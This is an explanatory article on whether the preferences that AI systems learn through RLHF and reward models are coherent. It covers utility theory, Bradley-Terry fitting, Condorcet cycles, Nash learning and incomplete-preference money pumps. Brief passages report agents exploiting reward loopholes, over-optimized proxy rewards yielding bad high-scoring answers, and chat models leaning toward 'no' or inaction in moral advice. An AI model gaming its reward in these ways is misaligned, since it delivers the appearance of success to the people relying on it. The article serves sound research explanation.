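# Are the preferences that AI systems learn well-defined, unique and stable?

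## What does it mean for a learned preference to be well-defined, unique and stable?

A learned preference is a tendency to choose some outcomes over others that an AI system picks up in training, rather than from a rule written by a programmer. The system can learn from ordinary text, people's ratings of its answers, or a numerical reward for success at a task. AI researchers borrow the terms "preference" and "utility" from economics and decision theory to describe what it learns. Describing a system this way assumes that its preferences amount to an ordering of outcomes, that something determines which ordering it is, and that the ordering lasts.

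Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, show how these assumptions can fail. Suppose someone is on an important call while their roommate has a serious problem. Should they leave the meeting to help? Should they stay in the meeting rather than help? Answering "no" to either question amounts to answering "yes" to the other. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* used this pair of questions to explain an experiment by Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) on four models from 2023 and 2024. Their paper, *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that most of the models leaned toward "no" however the question was worded, so their advice changed with the wording.

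Preferences are *well-defined* when at least one ordering fits them. If we treat each answer as a choice, one "no" ranks staying above leaving and the other ranks leaving above staying. No ordering can do both, so on this reading the preferences are not well-defined.

Preferences are *unique* when the evidence, or the training process, leaves only one possible ordering, apart from differences that never affect a choice. Suppose a system has chosen A over B and A over C, but has never been offered a choice between B and C. The rankings A, B, C and A, C, B both fit those choices.

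Preferences are *stable* under a particular change if they stay the same through it. The change has to be specified because a model might keep its ranking through any amount of rewording but lose it after another week of training. The roommate case could instead count as a failure of stability, because the model has an ordering of the two options under each wording. Whether to describe it as having no ordering or an ordering that changes depends on whether the wording is part of what the model is ranking.

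### Orderings, lotteries and utility

A *preference relation* specifies, for pairs of outcomes, which one an agent prefers or whether it considers them equally good. The relation is *complete* if it covers every pair. A pair is a *preferential gap* if the agent neither prefers one outcome nor considers the two equally good. The relation is *transitive* if an agent that prefers A to B and B to C always prefers A to C. The standard violation of transitivity is a *cycle*, in which the agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

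If preferences over a finite set of outcomes are complete and transitive, a *utility function* can represent them by giving preferred outcomes higher numbers. One such function scores each outcome by the number of outcomes it is at least as good as. Any other numbers in the same order represent the same preferences, so 1, 2, 3 could be replaced by 1, 2, 3000, and the spacing between the numbers has no meaning yet.

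Risk gives it a meaning. A *lottery* is a set of outcomes with a probability for each, and a sure outcome is the lottery that gives it probability 1. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about preferences over lotteries that rests on four conditions. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, use the same four as a test battery for language models:

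- Completeness: the agent ranks any two lotteries, ties allowed.
- Transitivity: if L is at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers L to M and M to N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M. This rules out an outcome so terrible that no odds, however long, could make the risk of it worth taking.
- Independence: mixing the same third lottery into both L and M, in the same proportion, never changes which of them the agent prefers.

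An agent that meets all four conditions chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function *u* on outcomes. L is at least as good as M exactly when the expected value of *u* is at least as high under L as under M. This function is unique up to a positive affine change, meaning that the only other functions that work have the form *a·u + b*, with *a* greater than zero. Continuity guarantees that any outcome between the worst and the best is exactly as good as some gamble on those two. If we set the utility of the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1, the utility of the outcome in between is the chance of the best in that gamble. The agent's choices therefore determine every utility once we have picked a zero point and a unit, as we do with Celsius or Fahrenheit.

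In one example, outcomes A, B and C have utilities 0, 2 and 3, and an agent chooses between B for certain and an even gamble on A or C.

| Utilities of A, B, C | B for certain | Even gamble on A or C | Choice | Chance of C at which the gamble equals B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 3 | 2 | 1.5 | B | 2/3 |
| 5, 9, 11 | 9 | 8 | B | 2/3 |
| 0, 4, 9 | 4 | 4.5 | the gamble | 4/9 |

Doubling the original numbers (0, 2, 3) and adding five gives 5, 9, 11, which preserves this choice and every other. Squaring the original numbers gives 0, 4, 9, which preserves the ranking but lowers the break-even chance from 2/3 to 4/9. The even gamble's 1/2 chance now exceeds the break-even chance, so the choice reverses. A learner that only sees how people rank sure outcomes therefore cannot tell 0, 2, 3 from 0, 4, 9, and a system that learned the wrong set would take gambles that those people would refuse.

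The theorem concerns a pattern of choices at one time. It doesn't require the agent to store or compute utilities, and it gives no reason to think the function that fits today's choices will fit next month's.

### Rewards, policies and discounting

Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, starts from a different kind of number, called a reward. Its standard setting is a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of situations, the actions available in each, and the probabilities with which an action in one situation leads to the next. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current situation and action, not on how the agent got there. A *reward function* assigns a reward to each step. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each situation, and training searches for a policy that maximizes expected total reward.

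The total reward an agent maximizes usually discounts later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 0.9 of its full value and a reward three steps away for about 0.73. The discount factor is part of the agent's preferences, because changing it can change the agent's choices even when the reward function stays the same. An agent choosing between a reward of 10 after one step and a reward of 12 after three takes the 10 at a factor of 0.9 (9 against about 8.7) and waits for the 12 at 0.95 (about 10.3 against 9.5).

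The discounted total scores a whole history of interaction, so it works like a utility function over histories. It can't be just any such function, because it has to be a sum of scores for single steps.

Traditionally, a designer wrote the reward function by hand. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) point out that it is hard to say what a suitable reward function would look like for a household robot, for example, and that agents exploit loopholes in rewards that miss what the designer meant. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead learns the objective from people's judgements.

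### How a language model gets its preferences

A language model begins with *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a vast amount of text. The resulting model does little more than continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example in which Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model at this stage, receives the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It outputs George W. Bush's name, then continues with stray web-page text about executive orders and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which has gone through the later stages of training, outputs Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

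Those later stages together make up *post-training*. In *supervised fine-tuning* the model trains on examples of good answers, still predicting one piece of text at a time. Next come comparisons. People see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and developers use the marks to train a *reward model*, a network that gives any answer a score. The usual link between scores and marks is the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the chance that a person picks answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, *r(A)* and *r(B)*:

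$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead to about 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change any prediction, which is one of several reasons that feedback doesn't determine a unique reward function.

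The spacing between a reward model's scores reflects how consistently people choose. A nine-to-one majority corresponds to a gap of about 2.2 points, whether the nine found the winner far better or only slightly better. In the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the spacing instead reflects which gambles an agent would accept. The two spacings need not match, so treating a reward model's scores as people's utilities requires a further assumption.

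In the reinforcement learning stage, the language model is the policy. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers normally add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, because the reward is, in Lambert's words, "at best a proxy objective", and optimizing it too hard produces high-scoring answers that aren't good.

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains the language model directly on the same comparisons, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. DPO still uses the Bradley–Terry formula, but an answer's score is now a multiple of the logarithm of the ratio between the probability the model gives that answer and the probability a frozen copy of the starting model gives it. Many training recipes also include reinforcement learning with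 verifiable rewards, where the reward comes from an automatic check, for instance of a mathematical answer, instead of human comparisons.

### Whose preferences?

"The preferences" could be those of the people who give feedback, the reward model fitted to that feedback, or the trained system. A claim about one may not be true of the others.

People who give feedback to train AI systems do not always record what they would want on reflection, or even what they would record tomorrow. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) includes a small survey in which fifteen participants rated how harmful it would be to answer two requests, each in two wordings. The wording shifted the ratings significantly for one request and not for the other. The evidence is thin, and in at least one of the pairs the second wording also asks for more detail, so the raters may have been reacting to the content.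 Still, varying the wording is one way to look for a gap between what people prefer and what they record.

The reward model gives each answer to a prompt one number, so its ordering of the answers is always complete and transitive. That ordering is therefore no evidence that people's preferences are complete or transitive. If equal majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score, and the cycle appears as a tie.

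The trained system has only a policy. Training pushed that policy toward answers that the reward model scored highly on the training prompts. What the system chooses on other prompts is an open question.

People don't seem to share the system's bias toward "no" in the roommate case. On everyday dilemmas from the forum site Reddit, the gap between "yes" and "no" answers averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 for the four models, according to 404 Media. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a comparison between versions of one model, Llama 3.1. The chat version showed the bias, but the pretrained version and a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments did not. Chat training therefore probably introduced the bias, though the comparison covers only one model and can't show which of the several steps in chat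 training was responsible. A plausible explanation is that raters who judge one answer at a time never see the mirrored question, so they can't notice that the two answers conflict.

### When a pattern of choices counts as a preference

Tak and colleagues describe a coherent preference as a stable ordering that does not vary with framing or with the procedure used to elicit it. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) applies this demanding standard when it says that a model whose choice flips when the options swap places or change labels "is not expressing a preference". In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that merely renaming "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' moral choices.

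Even when a model's answers change with the format of the question, they may partly reflect a steady judgement, and a well-designed experiment can separate that judgement from the effect of the format. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models whether using a certain tool would be a wise choice, and also whether it would be a mistake. For each wording, they measured how strong the case for using the tool had to be before the model favoured using it. A bias toward answering "No" makes a model look more reluctant under the "wise choice" wording and less reluctant under the "mistake" wording, by the same amount. Half the difference between the two measurements is therefore the effect of the bias, and their average is the model's real threshold. In four of the sixteen models they tested this way, the bias accounted for most of the apparent reluctance.

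*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separates more of these influences on a model's answer, including where an option is printed. It then drops the fixed answers and has models state a decision in their own words, which another model classifies. These decisions largely agree with the same models' numerical ratings of the options. Agreement between such different methods is the sort of evidence that justifies saying that a model has a preference.

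A model's statements about itself are weaker evidence of its preferences. In one trace from Tak and colleagues, a Qwen3 model has to choose between receiving $20 and $30. It reasons that an AI cannot receive money and that the right answer is "Indifferent", but then answers $30.

As a working rule, we can reasonably call a pattern of choices a preference to the extent that it favors the same outcomes when the wording, order and answer format change, and predicts choices in untested formats. This rule doesn't require feelings or awareness. It has to allow for degrees because people don't satisfy it perfectly either.

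The rule depends on first deciding what counts as part of the outcome. Besides the tendency to say "no", Cheung and colleagues found that the models usually endorsed inaction over action, more strongly than people do. That could be a real preference, since an agent may care whether it causes harm by its own act. The tendency to say "no" would be a preference only if the agent cared about the word itself. That is logically possible, but if we allowed such preferences, almost any behaviour would count as pursuing some preference.

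Tak and colleagues test for completeness by offering each pair of options in both orders. They count it as a violation if the model answers that the options are incomparable or if its choice changes with the order. Only the incomparable answer points to a preferential gap. A choice that changes with the order is a failure of stability, and it could occur even on a pair that the model ranks firmly in every other format. *Mind the Gap* (2026) handles part of the problem by adding "equal preference" and "depends / cannot decide" to the two ordinary answers, so that a model no longer has to pick an option when it has a tie or a gap.

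## Is there always an ordering or reward function that fits the preferences?

Not always, and the failure doesn't require anyone to be irrational. Suppose three annotators rank three answers to the same prompt. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Each annotator's preferences are transitive. But two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority goes round in a circle. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in the eighteenth century, and a circle of majorities is now called a *Condorcet cycle*. (A language model's own choices can also cycle if they mix several competing orderings, according to *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026).)

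To match these majorities, a reward model would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A, which is impossible. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a two-thirds majority corresponds to a score gap of log 2, or about 0.69. The three gaps around the cycle would have to add up to about 2.08, but score differences around any cycle add up to zero.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains why the best Bradley–Terry fit turns such a cycle into a tie. With unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, the best fit ranks answers by their *Borda score*, the chance that a random person prefers the answer to a randomly drawn rival. It does this because it makes each answer's average predicted win rate equal its actual one. In the cycle, A wins two thirds of its comparisons with B and one third of those with C, an average of one half. B and C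 also average one half, so the model predicts one half for every pair. Taking a majority vote on each pair before training, as many developers do, doesn't break the tie, because each answer still beats one rival and loses to the other.

Because the three answers have equal scores, reinforcement learning leaves their relative probabilities the same as before training if it reaches its optimum. The three clear majorities in the feedback therefore have no effect on the result.

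### When a reward model exists

The problem can arise even without the Bradley–Terry formula. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) require only that a reward model give the higher score, by any margin, to whichever answer the majority prefers. They prove that, if no pair of answers is exactly tied, such a reward model exists if and only if the majority preferences contain no Condorcet cycle.

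We have already seen why a cycle rules out a reward model. If there are no cycles, we can always build a reward model that fits the preferences. We start from any answer and keep moving to one that beats it. We can never come back to an earlier answer, so we must eventually reach one that nothing beats. We give that answer the highest score, set it aside, and repeat with the rest.

It is enough to look for cycles of three answers. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one. Repeating this step reduces any longer cycle to three answers.

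Even if an ordering exists, standard training may not find it. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two annotators rank three answers A, B, C and three rank them C, A, B. The majority preferences contain no cycle, and C beats each of the other answers by three votes to two. But everyone prefers A to B, so A has a higher Borda score (its average share of the vote against each other answer) than C. A scores 0.7, the average of 1 and 0.4, and C scores 0.6. The Bradley–Terry fit also ranks A first, and a language model trained hard enough on the fitted scores would always give answer A, even though most of the annotators prefer C.

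### How often do majorities cycle?

Three answers can be ranked in six ways. Liu and colleagues drew the shares of people holding each ranking at random, with every combination of shares equally likely, and about 6% of the combinations produced a cycle.

For larger sets of answers they prove a lower bound. With *n* answers and at least three annotators,

$$P(\text{at least one cycle}) \geq 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$$

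where *c₁* and *c₂* are positive constants. The chance of a cycle therefore approaches certainty exponentially fast as answers are added. The bound holds under either of two assumptions about where rankings come from. Under *impartial culture*, each annotator independently draws a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely. Under the *Luce model*, each answer has a positive weight, and annotators draw their first choice with probability proportional to weight, then their second choice from what remains, and so on. The weights must stay within fixed limits as the number of answers grows.

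I would not conclude from this that people at large have cyclic preferences.

Under impartial culture, the population splits evenly on every pair, so a panel's majorities depend entirely on who is on it. Under the Luce model, the chance that a random person ranks A above B is A's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the log of each weight as the score, so a reward function fits the population perfectly. Cycles appear only in the majority votes of a finite panel, and for a fixed set of answers with different weights, they would disappear as the panel grew.

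The limits on the weights also matter. If the best answer has ten times the weight of the worst, one person in eleven still ranks the worst above the best, which is hard to believe when the worst answer is plainly wrong. Liu and colleagues also note that in practice annotators rank only a few answers, but the bound matters most when there are many.

Data from real panels suggest more agreement than impartial culture assumes. For *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) asked panels of five professional designers to compare pictures from four image generators on nine criteria, such as typography and colour harmony. Majority cycles were no more common on any criterion than the 21% that random rankings would produce, and the designers agreed with each other more than chance would predict. No individual designer's choices formed a cycle, but the designers kept comparing until their ranking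 settled, which may have removed some cycles.

Developers tend to treat cycles as errors in the data. The pipeline in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) corrects or down-weights labels in cycles that contradict a trusted reward model. This makes sense if an annotator made a mistake. In the three-annotator case nobody did, so changing a label means overriding an annotator's actual preference.

### Nash learning from human feedback

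Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, propose doing without scores. They train a *preference model*, a network that reads two answers together and predicts the chance that a random person prefers the first. Such a model can simply record two thirds for each step of the cycle. Training then looks for the policy that does best against its toughest rival:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

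Here *P(π ≻ π′)* is the chance that a random person prefers an answer from policy *π* to one from policy *π′*. This is a game in which two players each choose a policy. Its solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, where neither player can gain by changing only their own policy. A theorem by von Neumann guarantees that a solution exists even if the preferences cycle, and no other policy is preferred to the solution more than half the time.

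In the three-annotator case, the solution gives each answer a third of the time:

| Policy | Against always A | Against always B | Against always C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Always B | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Always C | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Each a third of the time | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

One advantage of the Nash policy is that small changes in the population no longer cause large changes in behaviour. Suppose 34% of people rank the answers A, B, C, another 33% rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 33% rank them C, A, B. A has a slightly higher Bradley–Terry score than B or C, so a policy that maximises the score with no penalty for leaving the starting model always answers A. If one percentage point of people moves from the first group to the second, that policy switches to always answering B. The Nash policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 34%, 32% and 34% before the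 move, and 34%, 34% and 32% after it. Munos and colleagues make the same point with a slightly different population.

Nash learning also handles near-duplicate answers better than Bradley–Terry scores do, a weakness of those scores that Halpern and colleagues identify. If a reworded copy of C is added to the original three answers, B beats two of its three rivals and A loses to two of its three, so B gets the highest score even though nobody's preferences have changed. The Nash policy can split C's third between the two wordings. Social choice theorists already knew this solution as the *maximal lottery*, and *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) shows that training still reaches it when people who are indifferent pick at random.

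The drawback is that there may no longer be a single best answer. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the Nash policy settles on one answer exactly when a majority prefers that answer to each alternative. Otherwise the best policy is a mixture of answers. Someone who asks the question once still gets one answer, and in the three-annotator case two thirds of people would have preferred a particular alternative to it. The policy is guaranteed not to lose to a rival policy, but that doesn't guarantee that people will like the answer they get.

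The mixture does not always protect minorities either. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three answers form a cycle but a fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the vote, so the Nash policy always gives the fourth answer. In another example, all four answers lie on a cycle, but the policy still gives one of them probability zero.

When a preference model's preferences cycle, they are not well-defined in the previous section's sense, but the policy still has a well-defined target. Munos and colleagues show that this target is also unique when the policy is penalised for moving away from the starting model. There is less evidence that training towards this target produces better language models. In their test on summarising text, the best Nash-trained model won about 60% of comparisons with a model trained by ordinary RLHF, as judged by another language model, PaLM 2 Large. They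 caution that the two methods relied on different learned models, so the test wasn't meant to show which is superior.

### What the reward model can tell apart

A reward model first turns an answer into a list of numbers, called a *representation* or embedding, and then computes a score from those numbers. Two answers with the same representation must therefore get the same score, so whether the model encounters a cycle in the preferences depends partly on which answers have different representations.

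Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) prove in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that a reward model's excess loss is the sum of two parts. Excess loss is how much worse the model predicts people's choices than a model that knew the true split on every pair. The *embedding loss* comes from treating different answers as the same. The *agreement cost* comes from preferences that the representation preserves but no set of scores can fit.

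In the three-annotator case, predicting one half for every pair adds about 0.057 to the training loss per comparison, in natural-logarithm units. If the representation can't distinguish the three answers, all of this is embedding loss, and no cycle appears because the reward model effectively has only one answer to score. If the representation distinguishes all three, the embedding loss is zero and the agreement cost is 0.057, so the extra detail exposes the cycle but doesn't improve the predictions.

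More generally, the paper shows that as a representation becomes more detailed, a lower bound on the embedding loss falls while a lower bound on the agreement cost rises. The same holds for DPO. In experiments on joke ratings, sushi rankings and human comparisons of chatbot answers, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as predicted. The sum of the two was often lowest for a representation of intermediate size.

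A more detailed representation can reproduce any scores that a coarser one allows, so with the best possible fit the total loss can't go up. If a larger representation does worse overall, the cause must be in how the scores were fitted, for example a limit on their size or incomplete optimisation. The split between the two kinds of loss doesn't depend on this, and it means that a reward model may show little sign of conflict among annotators only because it can't distinguish the answers they disagree about.

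### An ordering with no optimal policy

Even if the preferences form a complete and transitive ordering, there may be no best way to act on them over several steps. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023), in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, call a policy optimal if it does at least as well as any other policy from every situation that can arise. They construct an ordering for which no policy is optimal.

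Their example amounts to a game with two turns. On each turn, the agent either presses a button or doesn't, and then a fair coin lands heads or tails. The agent ranks lotteries over complete histories by the expected number of presses. More presses are better if every history in the lottery opens with no press and then heads, and fewer are better otherwise. Every lottery gets a number, so the ordering is complete and transitive.

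At the start, no policy can guarantee that the first toss will be heads, so fewer presses are better and the best plan is never to press. Suppose the agent follows this plan and the coin lands heads. Every history still possible now begins with no press and then heads, so more presses are better and the agent should press on its second turn, although its ordering of lotteries has not changed. No policy can both press and not press in that situation, so none is optimal.

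This ordering lacks *consistency*. An ordering is consistent if, whenever B is at least as good as A, mixing the same third lottery into both in the same proportion leaves B's mixture at least as good as A's. In the game, pressing after heads is better on its own but worse once we mix in the histories where the coin lands tails.

Consistency is weaker than the independence condition in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Under consistency, mixing can turn a strict preference into a tie, which independence forbids, but it can't reverse the preference. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that if an ordering is complete, transitive and consistent, and the numbers of steps, actions and observations are finite, then some optimal policy doesn't randomise. We can find it by working backwards, choosing the best action in each possible final situation, then in each situation before that. Consistency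 ensures that improving a branch never makes the whole plan worse.

An optimal policy can therefore exist even when no reward function expresses the preferences. For example, suppose an agent ranks every lottery with some chance of a catastrophe below every lottery with none, and ranks the risky lotteries only by how likely the catastrophe is. It may prefer one safe outcome to another, but if we add the same 1% chance of catastrophe to both, it becomes indifferent between them. This violates independence but not consistency. Another agent might compare lotteries by one expected score and use a second only to break ties. No reward function can reproduce this, because the smallest difference in the first score would have to outweigh every difference in the second.

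The guarantee assumes that the policy can use the whole history so far. If an agent remembers only part of it, an optimal policy exists only if, for each set of histories the agent can't tell apart, some action is best in all of them. The theorem also requires a complete ordering, so it doesn't cover agents with preferential gaps.

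## Must an agent be able to compare every pair of outcomes?

In an example by the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre, a young man must choose between caring for his mother and leaving to fight for his country. He may prefer neither option and still deny that they are equally good. The completeness condition in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem forbids this preferential gap. Writers on AI risk have often assumed that a sufficiently capable system would meet all four conditions of the theorem, because violating them would lead it to give up outcomes it preferred. This argument supports completeness less well than it seems to.

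### Telling a gap from a tie

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, distinguishes a gap in an agent's preferences from a tie by *sweetening* one option, which means improving it slightly. If an agent has no preference between two pots of $10, adding a dollar to one pot makes the agent prefer it. Suppose the agent also has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album. Adding a dollar to the egg may still leave it with no preference. If so, the agent didn't value the egg and the album equally, because any improvement would have broken a tie.

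This test assumes that ties are transitive, which isn't always true. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes someone who likes sweet coffee but can't taste a difference of one lump of sugar. They are indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, but they prefer three lumps to one. Their preferences look incomplete on this test, although they can compare every pair. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, work out the exact conditions under which arguments of this kind reveal incompleteness. With language models, a small improvement may also fail to change an answer because the answer depends mostly on the format of the question.

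A single utility function can't represent a gap, but a set of them can. One option is at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected value. If the functions disagree, there is a gap. For example, one function might put more weight on money and another on memories:

| Option | Money-minded function | Sentimental function |
|---|---|---|
| Egg | 6 | 2 |
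| Egg and $1 | 7 | 3 |
| Album | 3 | 6 |

Both functions favour adding the dollar, so the agent prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone. They disagree about whether the album is better than the egg, with or without the dollar. A large enough payment would raise the egg above 6 on the second function, and the agent would then prefer the egg with the payment to the album. Preferences over lotteries can always be represented in this way if they are transitive and meet suitable versions of independence and continuity, even if they are incomplete.

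### What a reward model does with a gap

People who give feedback usually have to pick one of two answers. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, point out that someone who can't compare the answers may pick differently next time. A learner that assumes complete preferences will then treat her as partly irrational. In their model, an AI assistant then has less reason to defer to her.

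A reward model can turn a preferential gap into preferences that nobody has. Suppose people choose at random between the album and either version of the egg, but nine in ten prefer the egg with a dollar to the egg alone. No scores fit all three results, because the even splits require the album and both versions of the egg to have the same score, while the nine-to-one majority requires the two versions to be about 2.2 points apart.

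If each comparison appears equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit puts the album halfway between the two eggs. It predicts that 64% of people prefer the egg with a dollar to the album and 64% prefer the album to the egg alone. A language model trained on these scores would learn a complete ordering of the three options, even though the people it learned from had no preference between the album and either egg.

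### The money pump for completeness

Gaps seem to let an agent lose something for nothing. Thornley credits the philosopher Ruth Chang with suggesting the basic example in 1997. Suppose an agent knows from the beginning that it will receive two offers:

1. The agent has the egg and a dollar, and can exchange them for the album. It has no preference between the two, so it may accept.
2. The agent now has the album, and can exchange it for the egg without the dollar. Again it has no preference, so it may accept.

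If the agent accepts both offers, it ends up with only the egg, although it could have kept both the egg and the dollar. Philosophers call such a sequence of offers a *money pump*, because whoever makes the offers gains what the agent loses. The agent has followed a *dominated strategy*, meaning one it likes less than another that was available to it.

But the agent could also refuse either offer without going against its preferences. Gustafsson therefore constructs a version that is meant to force the loss. In terms of the egg and the album, the agent starts with the egg and $3 and knows all four offers in advance:

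| Offer | If the agent accepts | If the agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Egg and $2 | Go to offer 2 |
| 2 | Egg and $1 | Go to offer 3 |
| 3 | Album and $1 | Go to offer 4 |
| 4 | Album alone | Keep the egg and $3 |

Suppose the agent cannot compare the egg with the album, however much money comes with either. We can work backwards from the last offer.

At offer 4, the agent might take the album alone or keep the egg and $3. Refusing offer 3 could therefore leave it with the album alone, which is worse than the album and $1. Refusing also couldn't lead to anything it prefers to the album and $1. Gustafsson argues that a rational agent takes precautions in such a case and accepts offer 3.

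At offer 2, the agent is then effectively choosing between the egg with $1 and the album with $1, and it might choose either. Refusing offer 1 could therefore leave it with the egg and $1, which is worse than the egg and $2, and couldn't lead to anything it prefers to the egg and $2. By the same reasoning, it accepts offer 1 and loses a dollar, although refusing every offer would have cost it nothing.

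### Remembering what it turned down

Thornley replies that the agent can follow a simple rule of never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. In the two-offer example, an agent that has given up the egg and a dollar for the album will refuse to exchange the album for the egg alone. In the four-offer example, an agent that has refused the album and $1 won't later take the album alone, so refusing offer 3 is no longer risky. It also won't accept offer 2 after refusing offer 1. The argument for paying at the start therefore fails.

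He also argues that the rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it can look ahead. Suppose the agent has turned down A and must now choose between X and Y. The rule forbids X because the agent prefers A to X. This goes against the agent's preferences only if it prefers X to Y. But then, by transitivity, it also prefers A to Y, so an agent that looked ahead would have taken A instead of facing two worse options.

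Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, gives a more formal treatment, with theorems about how agents with gaps can avoid dominated strategies.

Gustafsson objects that an agent should ignore options it can no longer have. Once the agent has the album, it can no longer get the egg and dollar together, and the loss of that option is a sunk cost. He thinks that if the agent has no preference between the album and the egg alone, choosing either one can't be irrational.

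That may be right as an account of rationality, but predictions about AI systems don't depend on it, because a trained system can follow a rule whether or not the rule has a philosophical justification. Training that penalises avoidable losses could remove the gaps in the system's preferences or teach it to remember what it turned down, and we can't tell which from the money pump argument.

Thornley notes that Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume that preferences are complete, so the theorem's other conditions also lose some of their support if completeness is dropped. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't restore that support, because it isn't about dominated strategies.

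### Do the gaps still make a difference?

An agent that follows Thornley's rule can look as if its preferences are complete. After exchanging the egg and a dollar for the album, it refuses the egg alone, just as it would if it preferred the album. Whenever an agent looks ahead and ends up with an outcome to which it prefers no available alternative, some complete ordering ranks that outcome first, so watching the agent once can't show that its preferences are incomplete.

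Watching the agent start afresh many times might show whether it is indifferent between the album and the egg or unable to compare them. If it can't compare them, it could choose the album on some occasions and the egg on others, and adding a dollar to the egg needn't change how often it chooses each. An indifferent agent would choose the egg every time once we added the dollar.

Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that agents have an incentive to get rid of their gaps. They imagine two people, John and David, who share a pizza and exchange it for another only if both prefer the new one. The pair acts like a single agent with two utility functions:

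| Topping | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. In a simplified version of the example, they are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy. If they have mushroom, someone offers them anchovy for it. If they have anchovy, someone offers them pepperoni. They have four possible plans:

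| Plan | Result | David's expected utility | John's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both trades | Half mushroom, half anchovy | 2 | 1.5 |
| Accept both trades | Half anchovy, half pepperoni | 2.5 | 2 |
| Accept only anchovy | All anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Accept only pepperoni | Half mushroom, half pepperoni | 1.5 | 2.5 |

One of them vetoes each trade, so they refuse both. But they would both do better if they agreed in advance to accept both trades, since this replaces mushroom with pepperoni and leaves the chance of anchovy unchanged. If they started with anchovy more often than with mushroom, they could keep the chance of anchovy unchanged by accepting pepperoni only some of the time.

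Wentworth and Lorell claim that a similar agreement is possible whenever an agent prefers one outcome to another and has no preference between either of them and a third. The sweetening test checks for this pattern. The agreement completes the pair's preferences, with pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. They conclude that agents with such gaps will tend to commit themselves to more complete preferences.

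In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley replied that the argument covers only a short-sighted veto rule, under which the pair refuses any trade that one person dislikes and ignores the combined effect of the refusals. An agent that compared whole plans would reject the first plan, because the second scores higher on both utility functions, and it wouldn't need to remove the gaps in its preferences beforehand. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their setup is awkward, because the agents ignore the future when they trade but consider it when they sign the agreement. They suggest that it could still describe a system whose designer or training process optimises its preferences in advance.

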